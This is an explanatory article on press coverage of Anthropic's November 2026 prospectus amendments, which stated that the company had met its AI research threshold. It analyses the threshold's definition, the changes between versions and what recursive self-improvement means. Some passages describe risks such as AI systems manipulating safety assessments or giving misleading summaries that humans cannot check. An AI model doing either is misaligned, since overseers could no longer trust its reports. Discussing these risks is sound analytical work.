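# How the press reported Anthropic's November 2026 disclosure on recursive self-improvement

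## What did Anthropic disclose in November 2026, and where?

In November 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot Claude, told investors that AI was speeding up the company's research enough to matter under its safety policy. It did so in amended versions of its prospectus, the document that describes a share sale to possible buyers, shortly before its shares were due to go on public sale. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in the policy, and on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the second statement on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

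Several news sites covered the disclosure as a story about recursive self-improvement, roughly the idea of an AI that builds a better AI, which then builds a better one. The sites disagreed about what had happened.

### The company and its prospectus

Former leaders of OpenAI formed Anthropic in 2021. In *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*, Ortutay and Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press that private investors had valued the company at $965 billion earlier in the year. They wrote that the share sale could become the largest ever, exceeding the record $86 billion that SpaceX raised in June. They also mentioned an essay from a few weeks earlier in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for slowing the development of the most advanced AI.

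A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator. It usually uses Form S-1, most of which is the prospectus. Anthropic filed its 335-page *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to its cover, the information in it "is not complete and may be changed", and the company may not sell the shares until the registration takes effect. Companies make changes by filing an amended version, known as an S-1/A, and Anthropic filed two in the first ten days of November. "The filing" can therefore mean any of three texts, which differ on the point that the press reported.

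The cover also carries a disclaimer that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has passed judgment on the accuracy of the prospectus. Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold was its own assessment under its own policy, and no public authority had confirmed it.

The prospectus's risk factors, which begin on page 26, describe for investors what could harm the company or the value of its shares. In October, Anthropic gave a warning of this kind when it said it might notice a sharp acceleration in its research only after it had happened.

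Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It released the first version in September 2023, and the current one, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy includes an AI research threshold, which is reached when AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

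### What recursive self-improvement means

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of recursive self-improvement to 1965 and to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, later popularised the term recursive self-improvement, which people in the field often shorten to RSI.

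The most important definition for reading the filings comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of 4 June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The system has to work without human direction and produce a whole new model, whereas today's systems contribute pieces of one. "We are not there yet", they wrote, adding that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

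Much of the essay describes how far Anthropic had already come. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark thought this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain, since it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

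Claude had also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In a more open-ended trial, a group of Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

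Anthropic said Claude still lacked judgment about which goals to pursue. The company tested a small part of this judgment using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

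Favaro and Clark thought the most likely future was one in which AI does most of the work of AI development and greatly speeds it up, while people still set the directions and judge the results. They treated full recursive self-improvement as a further possibility and a stall in progress as unlikely. So in Anthropic's view, research can get much faster without any system designing its own successor, and a company could cross a threshold for the pace of research while its staff were still running it.

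Other writers define recursive self-improvement more loosely than Anthropic does. Scientific American, covering the essay in June, defined it as the point at which AI systems can build their successors "with little human input", which still allows for some. It also reported Anthropic as claiming that AI systems may be "on the cusp" of it, which is stronger than the essay's own wording. *Anthropic Says Its Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered* (Pearl, 2026) uses a still looser definition, "the theoretical point at which AI technology can improve itself". One could argue that Claude, which writes most of Anthropic's code, met that definition some time ago, though it plainly had not met Anthropic's.

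Anthropic published newer figures on 17 September, between the essay and the prospectus. Claude was by then leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from zero in February, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with people still supervising. Huamani noted that it was unclear from the announcement how close the company believed it was to recursive self-improvement.

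### Three descriptions and the order of events

The technology site Gizmodo published Pearl's article under a headline that said an alarm had been "triggered", with a subheading that added "RSI isn't happening". The news site NewsBytes reportedly wrote that Anthropic "may have achieved" recursive self-improvement. Developpez.com, a French-language site for software developers, ran *Anthropic met en garde que son IA Claude est dangereusement proche*, whose headline has Anthropic warning that Claude is "dangerously close" to recursive self-improvement.

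The text of the prospectus changed during these weeks, so the dates matter. Zinner (2026) compared the three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, two days after the last one came out, and most of the November dates below follow that account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes its essay on recursive self-improvement |
| 26 October | Anthropic files the original S-1 |
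| 2 November | First amendment: Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| By 3 November | Developpez.com publishes its article |
| 9 November | Date of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold |
| 16 November | Gizmodo publishes Pearl's article |
| 19 November | Scheduled first day of trading in Anthropic's shares |
| Unknown | NewsBytes publishes its article |

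Anthropic made the disclosure of 10 November in a paragraph of a prospectus filed with the SEC, where few people would come across it. Zinner looked for a separate announcement in the company's newsroom and on its policy page, and had found none by 12 November. Pearl wrote that Anthropic had made the statement "quietly". Anyone can read an SEC filing, though, and by 16 November Anthropic had also put its share-sale documents on a website of its own. But journalists who wanted to report the change had no press release or blog post to work from, and had to interpret the prospectus themselves.

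A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. In the 9 November card for Mythos 5.2, its newest model, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the AI research threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. A day later it told investors that it had met the same threshold. According to Zinner, both statements can be true because the card concerns a single model, while the amendment concerns where Anthropic expects its research as a whole to go. This seems right. It also makes the 10 November statement, the determination, harder to report than a model launch, because Anthropic had reached a formal decision about a trend, based partly on a forecast.

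### How to compare an article with the filing

A report's framing is its choice of words, emphasis and omissions, which shapes how readers understand an event. Framing can mislead readers even when every sentence is true. For example, a report could call the determination a revised forecast, or say that Anthropic had breached a safety limit. The documents give some support to both descriptions, but they would give readers very different ideas of what happened at the company.

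Judging a description fairly requires knowing which document it was based on. Developpez.com published its article by 3 November, so the article can only have drawn on the original S-1 or the first amendment. It would be wrong to fault it for omitting the determination or to credit it with reporting one. Pearl quoted from both November versions. The date of the NewsBytes article is unknown, so its phrase has to be checked against all three versions.

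The next four questions are what the article says happened, to what, when, and with what certainty. Approaching a threshold in a company policy is different from the arrival of AI that builds its own successor. A claim about Claude, as in the Developpez.com headline, also differs from one about the pace of Anthropic's research across many models. Anthropic described the threshold as imminent on 2 November and as already met on 10 November, but it was met partly because of expectations about models that do not exist yet.

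Certainty is the easiest of these to misjudge, because cautious wording can introduce a very large claim. "May have achieved" sounds careful, and "may" does lower the odds, but the possibility it raises is still that Anthropic has built a system able to design its own successor without human help.

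## What would have to happen for Anthropic's AI research threshold to be met?

Whether "may have achieved" overstated the news depends partly on what the threshold measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the threshold in a table row headed "Automated R&D in key domains" (research and development). Anthropic meets it if its models could replace its researchers or if progress accelerates dramatically, and a forecast of that acceleration is enough.

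The row covers AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company tests only for AI research, since its models are probably strongest there and their abilities are easier to assess. It also sees a particular danger in faster AI research, which could make the threats in the table's other rows (chemical and biological weapons, and sabotage by AI systems) develop very quickly.

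### Replacing the research staff

Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of 5. This seems to mean that the models may cost up to five times as much as the people. On that reading, if the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for up to $5 billion a year would meet the threshold.

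The threshold concerns ability, so Anthropic could meet it without dismissing anyone or handing over any work. It is still hard to meet because it covers the entire research staff. A model that wrote all of the company's code but could not tell which experiments were worth running would fail, since choosing experiments is part of a research scientist's job. In June, Anthropic said Claude still lacked this kind of judgment.

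### Doubling the rate of progress

The other way to meet the threshold is through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has more conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in what it calls "AI aggregate capabilities".

The policy uses the word "expect", so Anthropic can declare the threshold met before any doubling has happened. This differs from everyday English, where meeting a threshold for faster progress would mean the company had already sped up. The policy doesn't specify how confident the company has to be or how far ahead it may look. Anthropic's determination of 10 November rested partly on expectations.

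Allowing forecasts makes sense because measuring a rate of progress can take several model releases, and by then a company would be well into the acceleration it was trying to detect. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes the threshold as an "early warning" in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

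To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as each of two baselines. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to AI research, which it has to estimate because nobody can observe it. The second is the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over an extended period (at least three model generations) without significant help from AI. Requiring three generations prevents one unusually good model from setting the baseline.

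In practice, progress must be twice as fast as the higher of the two baselines. Suppose a chip shortage would cut progress to half its historical best without AI's help. AI tools that doubled that reduced rate would only restore the old best, and they would have to quadruple it to satisfy both comparisons. Anthropic explained in July that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, however much AI was helping. It argued that there could then be a strong case for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate.

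Besides a doubling against both baselines, the threshold requires that the automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. A company would not qualify if it doubled its progress by buying many more chips, or if its AI tools gave it a single large boost and then stopped improving.

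But "plausible" is a low standard of proof. Anthropic doesn't have to show that automation caused the doubling, which would be difficult at a company that is also hiring people and adding computing power. The policy also names no index or test for "aggregate capabilities", so two careful people could disagree about whether the same data showed that progress had doubled. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it is hard to turn into something the company can measure.

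### Why double the rate is 81x and not 18x

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as AI advancing as much in one year as it would in two at the baseline rate. Its example, given in a footnote, supposes that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods let them get 3 times as much out of each unit. Together, these gains are worth 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power, which Anthropic calls a 9x "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate brings an effective scaleup of about 81x.

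Doubling the rate of progress from a baseline of 9x a year gives 81x a year, not 18x, because progress of this kind multiplies. In general, if a baseline year multiplies the effective scale by *g*, a year at *k* times the rate multiplies it by *g* to the power *k*. The effective scale triples every six months at 9x a year and every three months at 81x. At 18x it would triple about every four and a half months, only about a third faster than the baseline.

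Anthropic points out in the same footnote that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress", so AI could double researchers' productivity without doubling progress. Researchers mainly improve methods, while growth in computing power depends more on chips, data centres and money. Using Anthropic's example numbers, suppose AI made researchers twice as productive and, optimistically, that methods then improved at twice the usual rate. If computing power kept growing as before, overall progress would be only one and a half times as fast. To double overall progress, methods would have to improve at three times the usual rate.

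| Case | Gain from computing power | Gain from methods | Effective scaleup in a year | Rate compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3x | 3x | 9x | 1 |
| Methods improve at twice the usual rate | 3x | 9x | 27x | 1.5 |
| Methods improve at three times the usual rate | 3x | 27x | 81x | 2 |

Even the middle row is probably generous to the researchers. They need computing power to test their ideas, and if they had twice as many ideas but the same number of chips, some ideas would have to wait. So the figures in Anthropic's June essay, such as eight times as much merged code per engineer, cannot show by themselves whether the company has met the threshold.

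### How the threshold differs from recursive self-improvement

Anthropic wrote in July that it intended the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", so a journalist who connected the two in November had some support from the company's policy. But the conditions in the row differ from Anthropic's June definition of recursive self-improvement, and either can be met without the other.

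A company could meet the threshold while people still chose every research question, approved every experiment and decided which models to train. It would do so if Claude wrote the code and ran the experiments so quickly that capabilities improved at twice the old rate, and each new model sped up the work further. This would not be recursive self-improvement in the June sense, because people would still be directing all of the research.

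A model might design and train its successor without human help, but take as long as the human staff would have taken and cost twenty times as much. That would be recursive self-improvement by the June definition. But the model would be too expensive to count as a replacement for the staff, and there would be no dramatic acceleration either, unless Anthropic expected a faster pace to follow. The company could therefore have built what the headlines were about without meeting its threshold. If the same model cost only four times as much as the staff and could also do the rest of their work, Anthropic would meet the threshold even though progress was no faster.

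Anthropic could meet the threshold just by expecting models still in development to double the speed of its research, even if that research was no faster than before and Claude's role in it had not changed.

Of the two ways to meet the threshold, replacing the research staff comes much closer to recursive self-improvement. Models that could do everything Anthropic's scientists and engineers do could presumably build a new model. If Anthropic had said in November that it met the threshold this way, the boldest descriptions in the press would have been much better supported. Zinner took the relevant threshold to be the one about doubling the pace of progress.

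### What Anthropic plans to do at the threshold

Beside each threshold in the policy's table, Anthropic sets out its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. It tracks progress on many of its own plans in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic updated on 19 October. For automated research, it plans to:

- Complete "moonshot" research projects on security, aimed at unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. For one project, Anthropic built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, though it put little of the effort into physical security. For another, it built a prototype that checks whether an output really came from a particular model. It said in October that it had broadly achieved its goals for both.
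- Achieve an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by staff or by AI systems. The target date is 1 January 2027.
- Carry out systematic alignment assessments, which examine how Claude tends to behave and draw partly on studies of the model's internal workings. Anthropic retired a related roadmap goal in October while it considers which goals are most effective. It acknowledged that it had challenged its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended.
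- Develop internal red-teaming, or deliberate attacks on its own safeguards, that finds more weaknesses than the outsiders who take part in its bug bounty programme. It completed this goal on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. On 24 comparisons involving its filters against biological weapons misuse, an automated system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once.
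- Publish risk reports on the status of all this work, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Anthropic had already started most of this work, and the row contains no deadlines for it. The dates come from the roadmap, which Anthropic describes as setting public goals that are "not hard commitments". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found the roadmap and risk reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objecting that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what a good argument is.

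In the roadmap as it stood in October, Anthropic said AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate top-tier research "as soon as early 2027", and it expected to have accomplished most of the roadmap's goals by then. But Anthropic can meet the threshold by forecasting the acceleration, which could happen before that work is finished. On 10 November, the target date for "eyes on everything" was still more than seven weeks away.

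The rules on outside review have a similar gap. A separate section of the policy requires a full external review whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A determination based on future models may not make any existing model highly capable, so this rule might not apply immediately. However, the plan in the threshold row promises an outside review without mentioning redactions.

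Nothing in the row requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. In an appendix, it commits to delay them if necessary in two situations that depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then have to match those competitors' overall safety. It also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and in late November it went further than the row requires. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that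 safety and security could keep up with development.

### What Anthropic recommends for the whole industry

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding than its plans for itself. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should be able to argue strongly that access to the developer's products, or theft of its models, would not make even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly "SL4", a high level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The developer should make the same case about malicious insiders, including its own chief executive.

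Anthropic should also argue that its models do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It wants very high standards of evidence for this, because by then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and be able to manipulate the results.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations "unilaterally and unconditionally". It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This is a reasonable worry, but it means Anthropic has promised much less than it thinks would keep the risk low. An article that described the recommendations as Anthropic's obligations after 10 November would be wrong.

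### How the definition changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, when its policy still committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

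The February version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This could mean either twice the progress or twice the researcher productivity, and Anthropic explained in April that it meant progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) introduced the two ways of meeting the threshold and the phrase "observe or expect".

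At least one of the April changes was substantial, though Anthropic presented them as mostly clarifications. The February test concerned what a single model could do, but since April, a trend across many models, including ones Anthropic has not built yet, can meet the threshold. Without that change, Anthropic would have found it much harder to say in November that the threshold had been met, but not by its newest model.

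In July, version 3.4 made the threshold harder to meet. In April, Anthropic had compared progress only with the rate it would expect without significant AI help. Version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest extended rate Anthropic had seen. It also required that the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, rather than only that it "could lead" to it.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording "harder to parse but fine". He expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and he wants the bar for changing such rules to be much higher. The July revision took effect a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold, so it could be read as an example. But Anthropic declared the stricter version met four months later,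 so if it was trying to avoid the threshold, it did so only briefly.

The definition has not changed since. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as the latest, so the same wording applied to the original prospectus and both amendments.

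## What do the three versions of the filing say?

The definition stayed the same, so the changes Anthropic made to the prospectus between 26 October and 10 November came from a change in what it believed or in what it was willing to tell investors. The most important changes are in one paragraph of the risk factors. In October, that paragraph was a general warning that Anthropic might not notice its research speeding up. By 10 November, it included a formal decision that the company had met its threshold.

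The table compares the three versions, with a dash where Anthropic had not yet added a statement. Zinner and Pearl quoted most of this wording from the filings, and Rijo (2026) quoted more of the 2 November version in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Subject | 26 October | 2 November | 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an acceleration | Anthropic "may not identify" one "until after it has occurred" | Adds that it has "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | Keeps this admission |
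| Meeting the threshold | – | "may imminently meet" | "we made a determination that we have met this threshold" |
| Grounds | – | Internal estimates and expectations for future models | "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" |
| Current models | – | "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold" | Sentence removed |
| Name for the threshold | – | "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" | "AI research and development capability threshold" |
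| Work still to do | – | Anthropic is still assessing the data | "We continue to assess the underlying data" |

### The warning in October

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in the October prospectus. SpaceX's risk factors had taken up 38 pages in a document of more than 250. The warning about acceleration was one of many, and Anthropic worded it as a possibility, saying it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its rate of development until later.

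Anthropic could fail to notice how fast it was working because the pace that matters here is how quickly its models get better, which takes time to measure. In the 10 November version, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic said much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which are measurements that change some time after the thing they measure. If new AI tools made Anthropic's researchers much faster in January, the company might not be sure of it until the summer.

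Ortutay reported that the October version already warned that models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. The company said this could make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely and hurt its business. It also warned that AI systems needing less human oversight might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". The general concern about speed and safety was therefore in the prospectus from the start, but investors could not tell from the October warning whether Anthropic had ever missed an acceleration or thought another was close.

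### What Anthropic added on 2 November

The first amendment, Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, was mainly a financial update. Rijo explained that the October accounts ended at the end of June and the amendment extended them to the end of September. It also gave a total of about $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. The price range and the number of shares on offer were still blank. Anthropic also expanded its paragraph on acceleration.

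Anthropic added that it had "in the past not identified" an acceleration until after it happened, which it had previously described only as a possibility. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 gives a fuller version of the new text, in Chinese, in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) ("Anthropic warns that AI recursive self-improvement is close at hand"). In that translation, Anthropic doesn't say when the earlier acceleration took place, how large it was or how long the company took to notice.

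IT之家 reported that some models had made leaps in ability that the team failed to spot at the time, but the passage it translated is about the speed of research and development. A company can test every model thoroughly and still be slow to notice that the gains from one model to the next are getting larger.

Anthropic also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, meaning that it could do so soon but might not do so at all. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. The Chinese translation adds that Anthropic was not relying on existing models.

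In the translation, Anthropic introduces this sentence with "for example", directly after saying that it might notice an acceleration too late. If the English had the same structure, Anthropic presented the biggest news in the paragraph as an example of a more general risk. The example is slightly odd, because Anthropic was describing an acceleration that it could see coming. But this placement may help explain why a reader skimming 93 pages of risks could miss the news.

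The last addition was "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." Designating a model is a formal decision, and saying that Anthropic had not made it is a weaker claim than saying that the company had tested the models and found that they did not exceed the threshold. The company also said it was still assessing the data, which suggests that the question was open.

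Some of the coverage lost this distinction. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026), a short article based on a TechCrunch report, says near the top that current models "have not crossed it yet", though its body gives the point accurately. The Chinese version says Anthropic has concluded that no existing model has crossed "this red line". Both make Anthropic sound surer about its current models than it was.

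### The determination of 10 November

Eight days later, Anthropic replaced "may imminently meet" with a statement of a decision. In the passage Pearl quoted from the new version, Anthropic first said that "our use of AI systems has already been accelerating our research and development". It didn't say by how much, and even a small speed-up would make this true. It then forecast that it "may experience a further increase in the rate of progress in AI capabilities". The word "further" implies that the rate had already gone up.

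Anthropic then explained why a forecast was enough. The threshold applies where the company would "observe or expect" a specified degree of accelerated progress, and on that basis it "made a determination" that it had met the threshold. So it was definite about its decision but much less so about the acceleration. Similarly, a school that closes whenever it expects 20 centimetres of snow can decide firmly on Tuesday to close on Wednesday, even though the snow may not come.

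Anthropic's determination makes sense only if it expected a doubling, as the policy requires, but in the quoted passage it told investors only that progress "may" speed up further. Someone could agree with that while thinking a doubling unlikely.

Anthropic used "we" for whoever made the decision, and named no executive, committee or board in the passage. It also gave no date for the decision. On 2 November it had described the threshold as something it might soon meet, so it presumably decided in the week that followed.

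#### The two grounds

Anthropic said it had relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". This could mean a forecast about future models and a rate of progress it was already measuring or, if "expect" covers the whole phrase, forecasts of both. The first reading seems more natural, since people don't usually speak of expecting something "from" a rate of progress. It also makes the determination somewhat better supported, because an outsider with access to the company's data could check a measured rate but could only judge the reasoning behind a forecast.

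Pearl wrote that Anthropic had revised its determination "based on speculation". That fits the reason about future models but leaves out the overall rate of progress, which on the more natural reading was at least partly measured.

Anthropic also said that it had not relied on "what we have observed from current models". This means only that its current models were not the reason for its decision. It leaves open how close those models were to the threshold, and whether Anthropic used other observations, such as the trend across a series of models.

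#### What Anthropic removed

In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic took out the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. This probably doesn't mean that it had now designated one, because in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold. More likely, Anthropic removed the sentence because it no longer fitted. The company would have been telling investors that it had met a threshold and, a line or so later, that none of its models had been found to exceed it. The new clause about current models covers some of the same ground but is less informative, because it states only that the decision did not depend on those models and leaves out their formal status.

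Pearl noticed that Anthropic had also removed the phrase "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It referred instead to the "AI research and development capability threshold" and to "a specified degree" of acceleration. The new wording was drier, although the claim had become stronger. An investor who read only the new version of this passage would have to look in the policy to learn that the specified degree is a doubling.

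The new name is also less precise, because it covers both ways of meeting the threshold. Pearl worked out which one Anthropic meant from the words "observe or expect", which the policy uses only for acceleration. Anthropic was therefore not telling investors that Claude could do the work of all its researchers.

#### What Anthropic left open

Anthropic kept the sentence "We continue to assess the underlying data", but its meaning changed with the context. On 2 November, it suggested that Anthropic had not yet decided. On 10 November, it followed a decision, so Anthropic must have decided before it finished studying the evidence. According to Zinner, Anthropic also wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and would publish further reports.

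Zinner pointed out that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

"Future models" could include one that Anthropic had nearly finished training and could already partly test, or one that existed only as a plan. A forecast about the first would be far more reliable.

The policy at least sets a minimum for the increase, a doubling. But investors could not tell whether Anthropic expected to exceed that narrowly or by a wide margin, or how much of the increase had already taken place. If progress was already 1.9 times as fast as the baseline, Anthropic needed to forecast only a small further rise, but if it was 1.2 times as fast, the determination depended almost entirely on models that did not exist yet.

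The missing date makes the determination hard to prove wrong. If Anthropic had said it expected a doubling by the middle of 2027, anyone could have checked that summer. Without a date, slow progress in the first half of 2027 would be consistent with an acceleration still to come.

### Where Anthropic used the phrase "recursive self-improvement"

The coverage quotes one passage in which Anthropic used the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Pearl found it in the 2 November version, in a different section from the statement about the threshold. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out plans to monitor and reduce the risks "as we approach what has been termed 'recursive self-improvement'". IT之家 also translated the lines just before this, in which Anthropic wrote that using AI to develop more capable AI could create major safety risks, especially if it greatly sped up development.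 Neither article establishes whether the passage was already in the October version.

The main claim in the passage is that Anthropic has a plan for these risks. The phrase "as we approach" implies that the company is moving towards recursive self-improvement, but not how close it is. Anthropic takes that direction for granted a little more here than it did in June, when it called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable".

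It is also unclear which meaning of the term Anthropic intended. It had published its own strict definition five months earlier, but here it wrote "what has been termed", as if borrowing the phrase from others. The sentence makes more sense under a strict definition, since the company had arguably already met the loosest ones.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" does not appear in the threshold paragraph that IT之家 translated from the 2 November version, or in the passage that Pearl quoted from the 10 November version. Hunt wrote that Anthropic might soon meet its "RSI threshold", but the filing's wording was "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The substitution is understandable because Anthropic had linked the threshold to recursive self-improvement in July, but a reader of Hunt's article would probably assume that Anthropic had used the term in that sentence.

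Anthropic also wrote about the idea in other words. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October version that the core of Anthropic's business plan was "closing the loop", which he treated as another name for recursive self-improvement. He added that Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. His reading of the phrase has some support in the June essay, where Anthropic used "Closing the loop" as the title of the last stage in a timeline of its own work. At that stage, which Anthropic dated "20XX?", AI agents could build and train models themselves, and Claude could continuously improve future versions of Claude.

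If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic told investors in October that it was trying to achieve recursive self-improvement, which its own risk factors warned about. That would make the subject more central to the prospectus than the single passage in Pearl's article suggests, but having it as an aim would not mean it was any closer to happening.

The founders also addressed this subject in their letter to prospective shareholders. As Pearl quotes it, they wrote that building AI safely may require Anthropic, and ideally the whole industry, "to modulate the extremely fast pace at which AI capabilities are compounding". They thought this especially important when the cause was "AI systems building themselves". They did not say whether AI systems were already doing so.

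### Human supervision and Claude's part in the research

Anthropic also told investors on 2 November that, in Hunt's paraphrase, it did not expect to be able to let Claude build its own successors safely if Claude worked entirely by itself and people could not meaningfully supervise or understand what it was doing. Anthropic expected this to remain true "if and when" such autonomous development became technically possible.

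Anthropic does not use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in this passage, but what it describes is very close to its June definition of the term. The passage is therefore better evidence than the threshold paragraph of where the company thought it stood. The words "if and when" show that, in early November, Anthropic thought a Claude that could design its successors alone might never arrive.

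Anthropic was predicting in this passage what it could do safely, not making a promise, and a company can revise a prediction when its methods improve or its competitors pull ahead. IT之家 reported the passage as a commitment to keep people involved in research for the foreseeable future, and its translation says that Anthropic does "not plan" to let Claude work in this way. But the translation also keeps the word "safely", which makes little sense there because nobody would announce that they do not plan to do something safely. The English original was probably about what Anthropic expected to be able to do, as in Hunt's version.

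Another warning helps explain the mention of understanding as well as supervision. Anthropic wrote that as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". Zinner quoted this after the second amendment. For example, Claude agents might run a thousand experiments overnight, another Claude agent might summarise the results, and a researcher might read the summary in the morning and approve the next thousand. A person would have authorised every step, but the researcher would know only what Claude had reported and might not notice if the summary were wrong or misleading.

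How close Anthropic is to this situation depends on how much of the work Claude already does. In the quoted passages, the company said only that its use of AI had "already been accelerating" its research. It did not say what share of its code or research AI produced. The best-known figures for both come from Anthropic's June essay and its September announcement, so an article that used them to explain the filing was combining separate sources.

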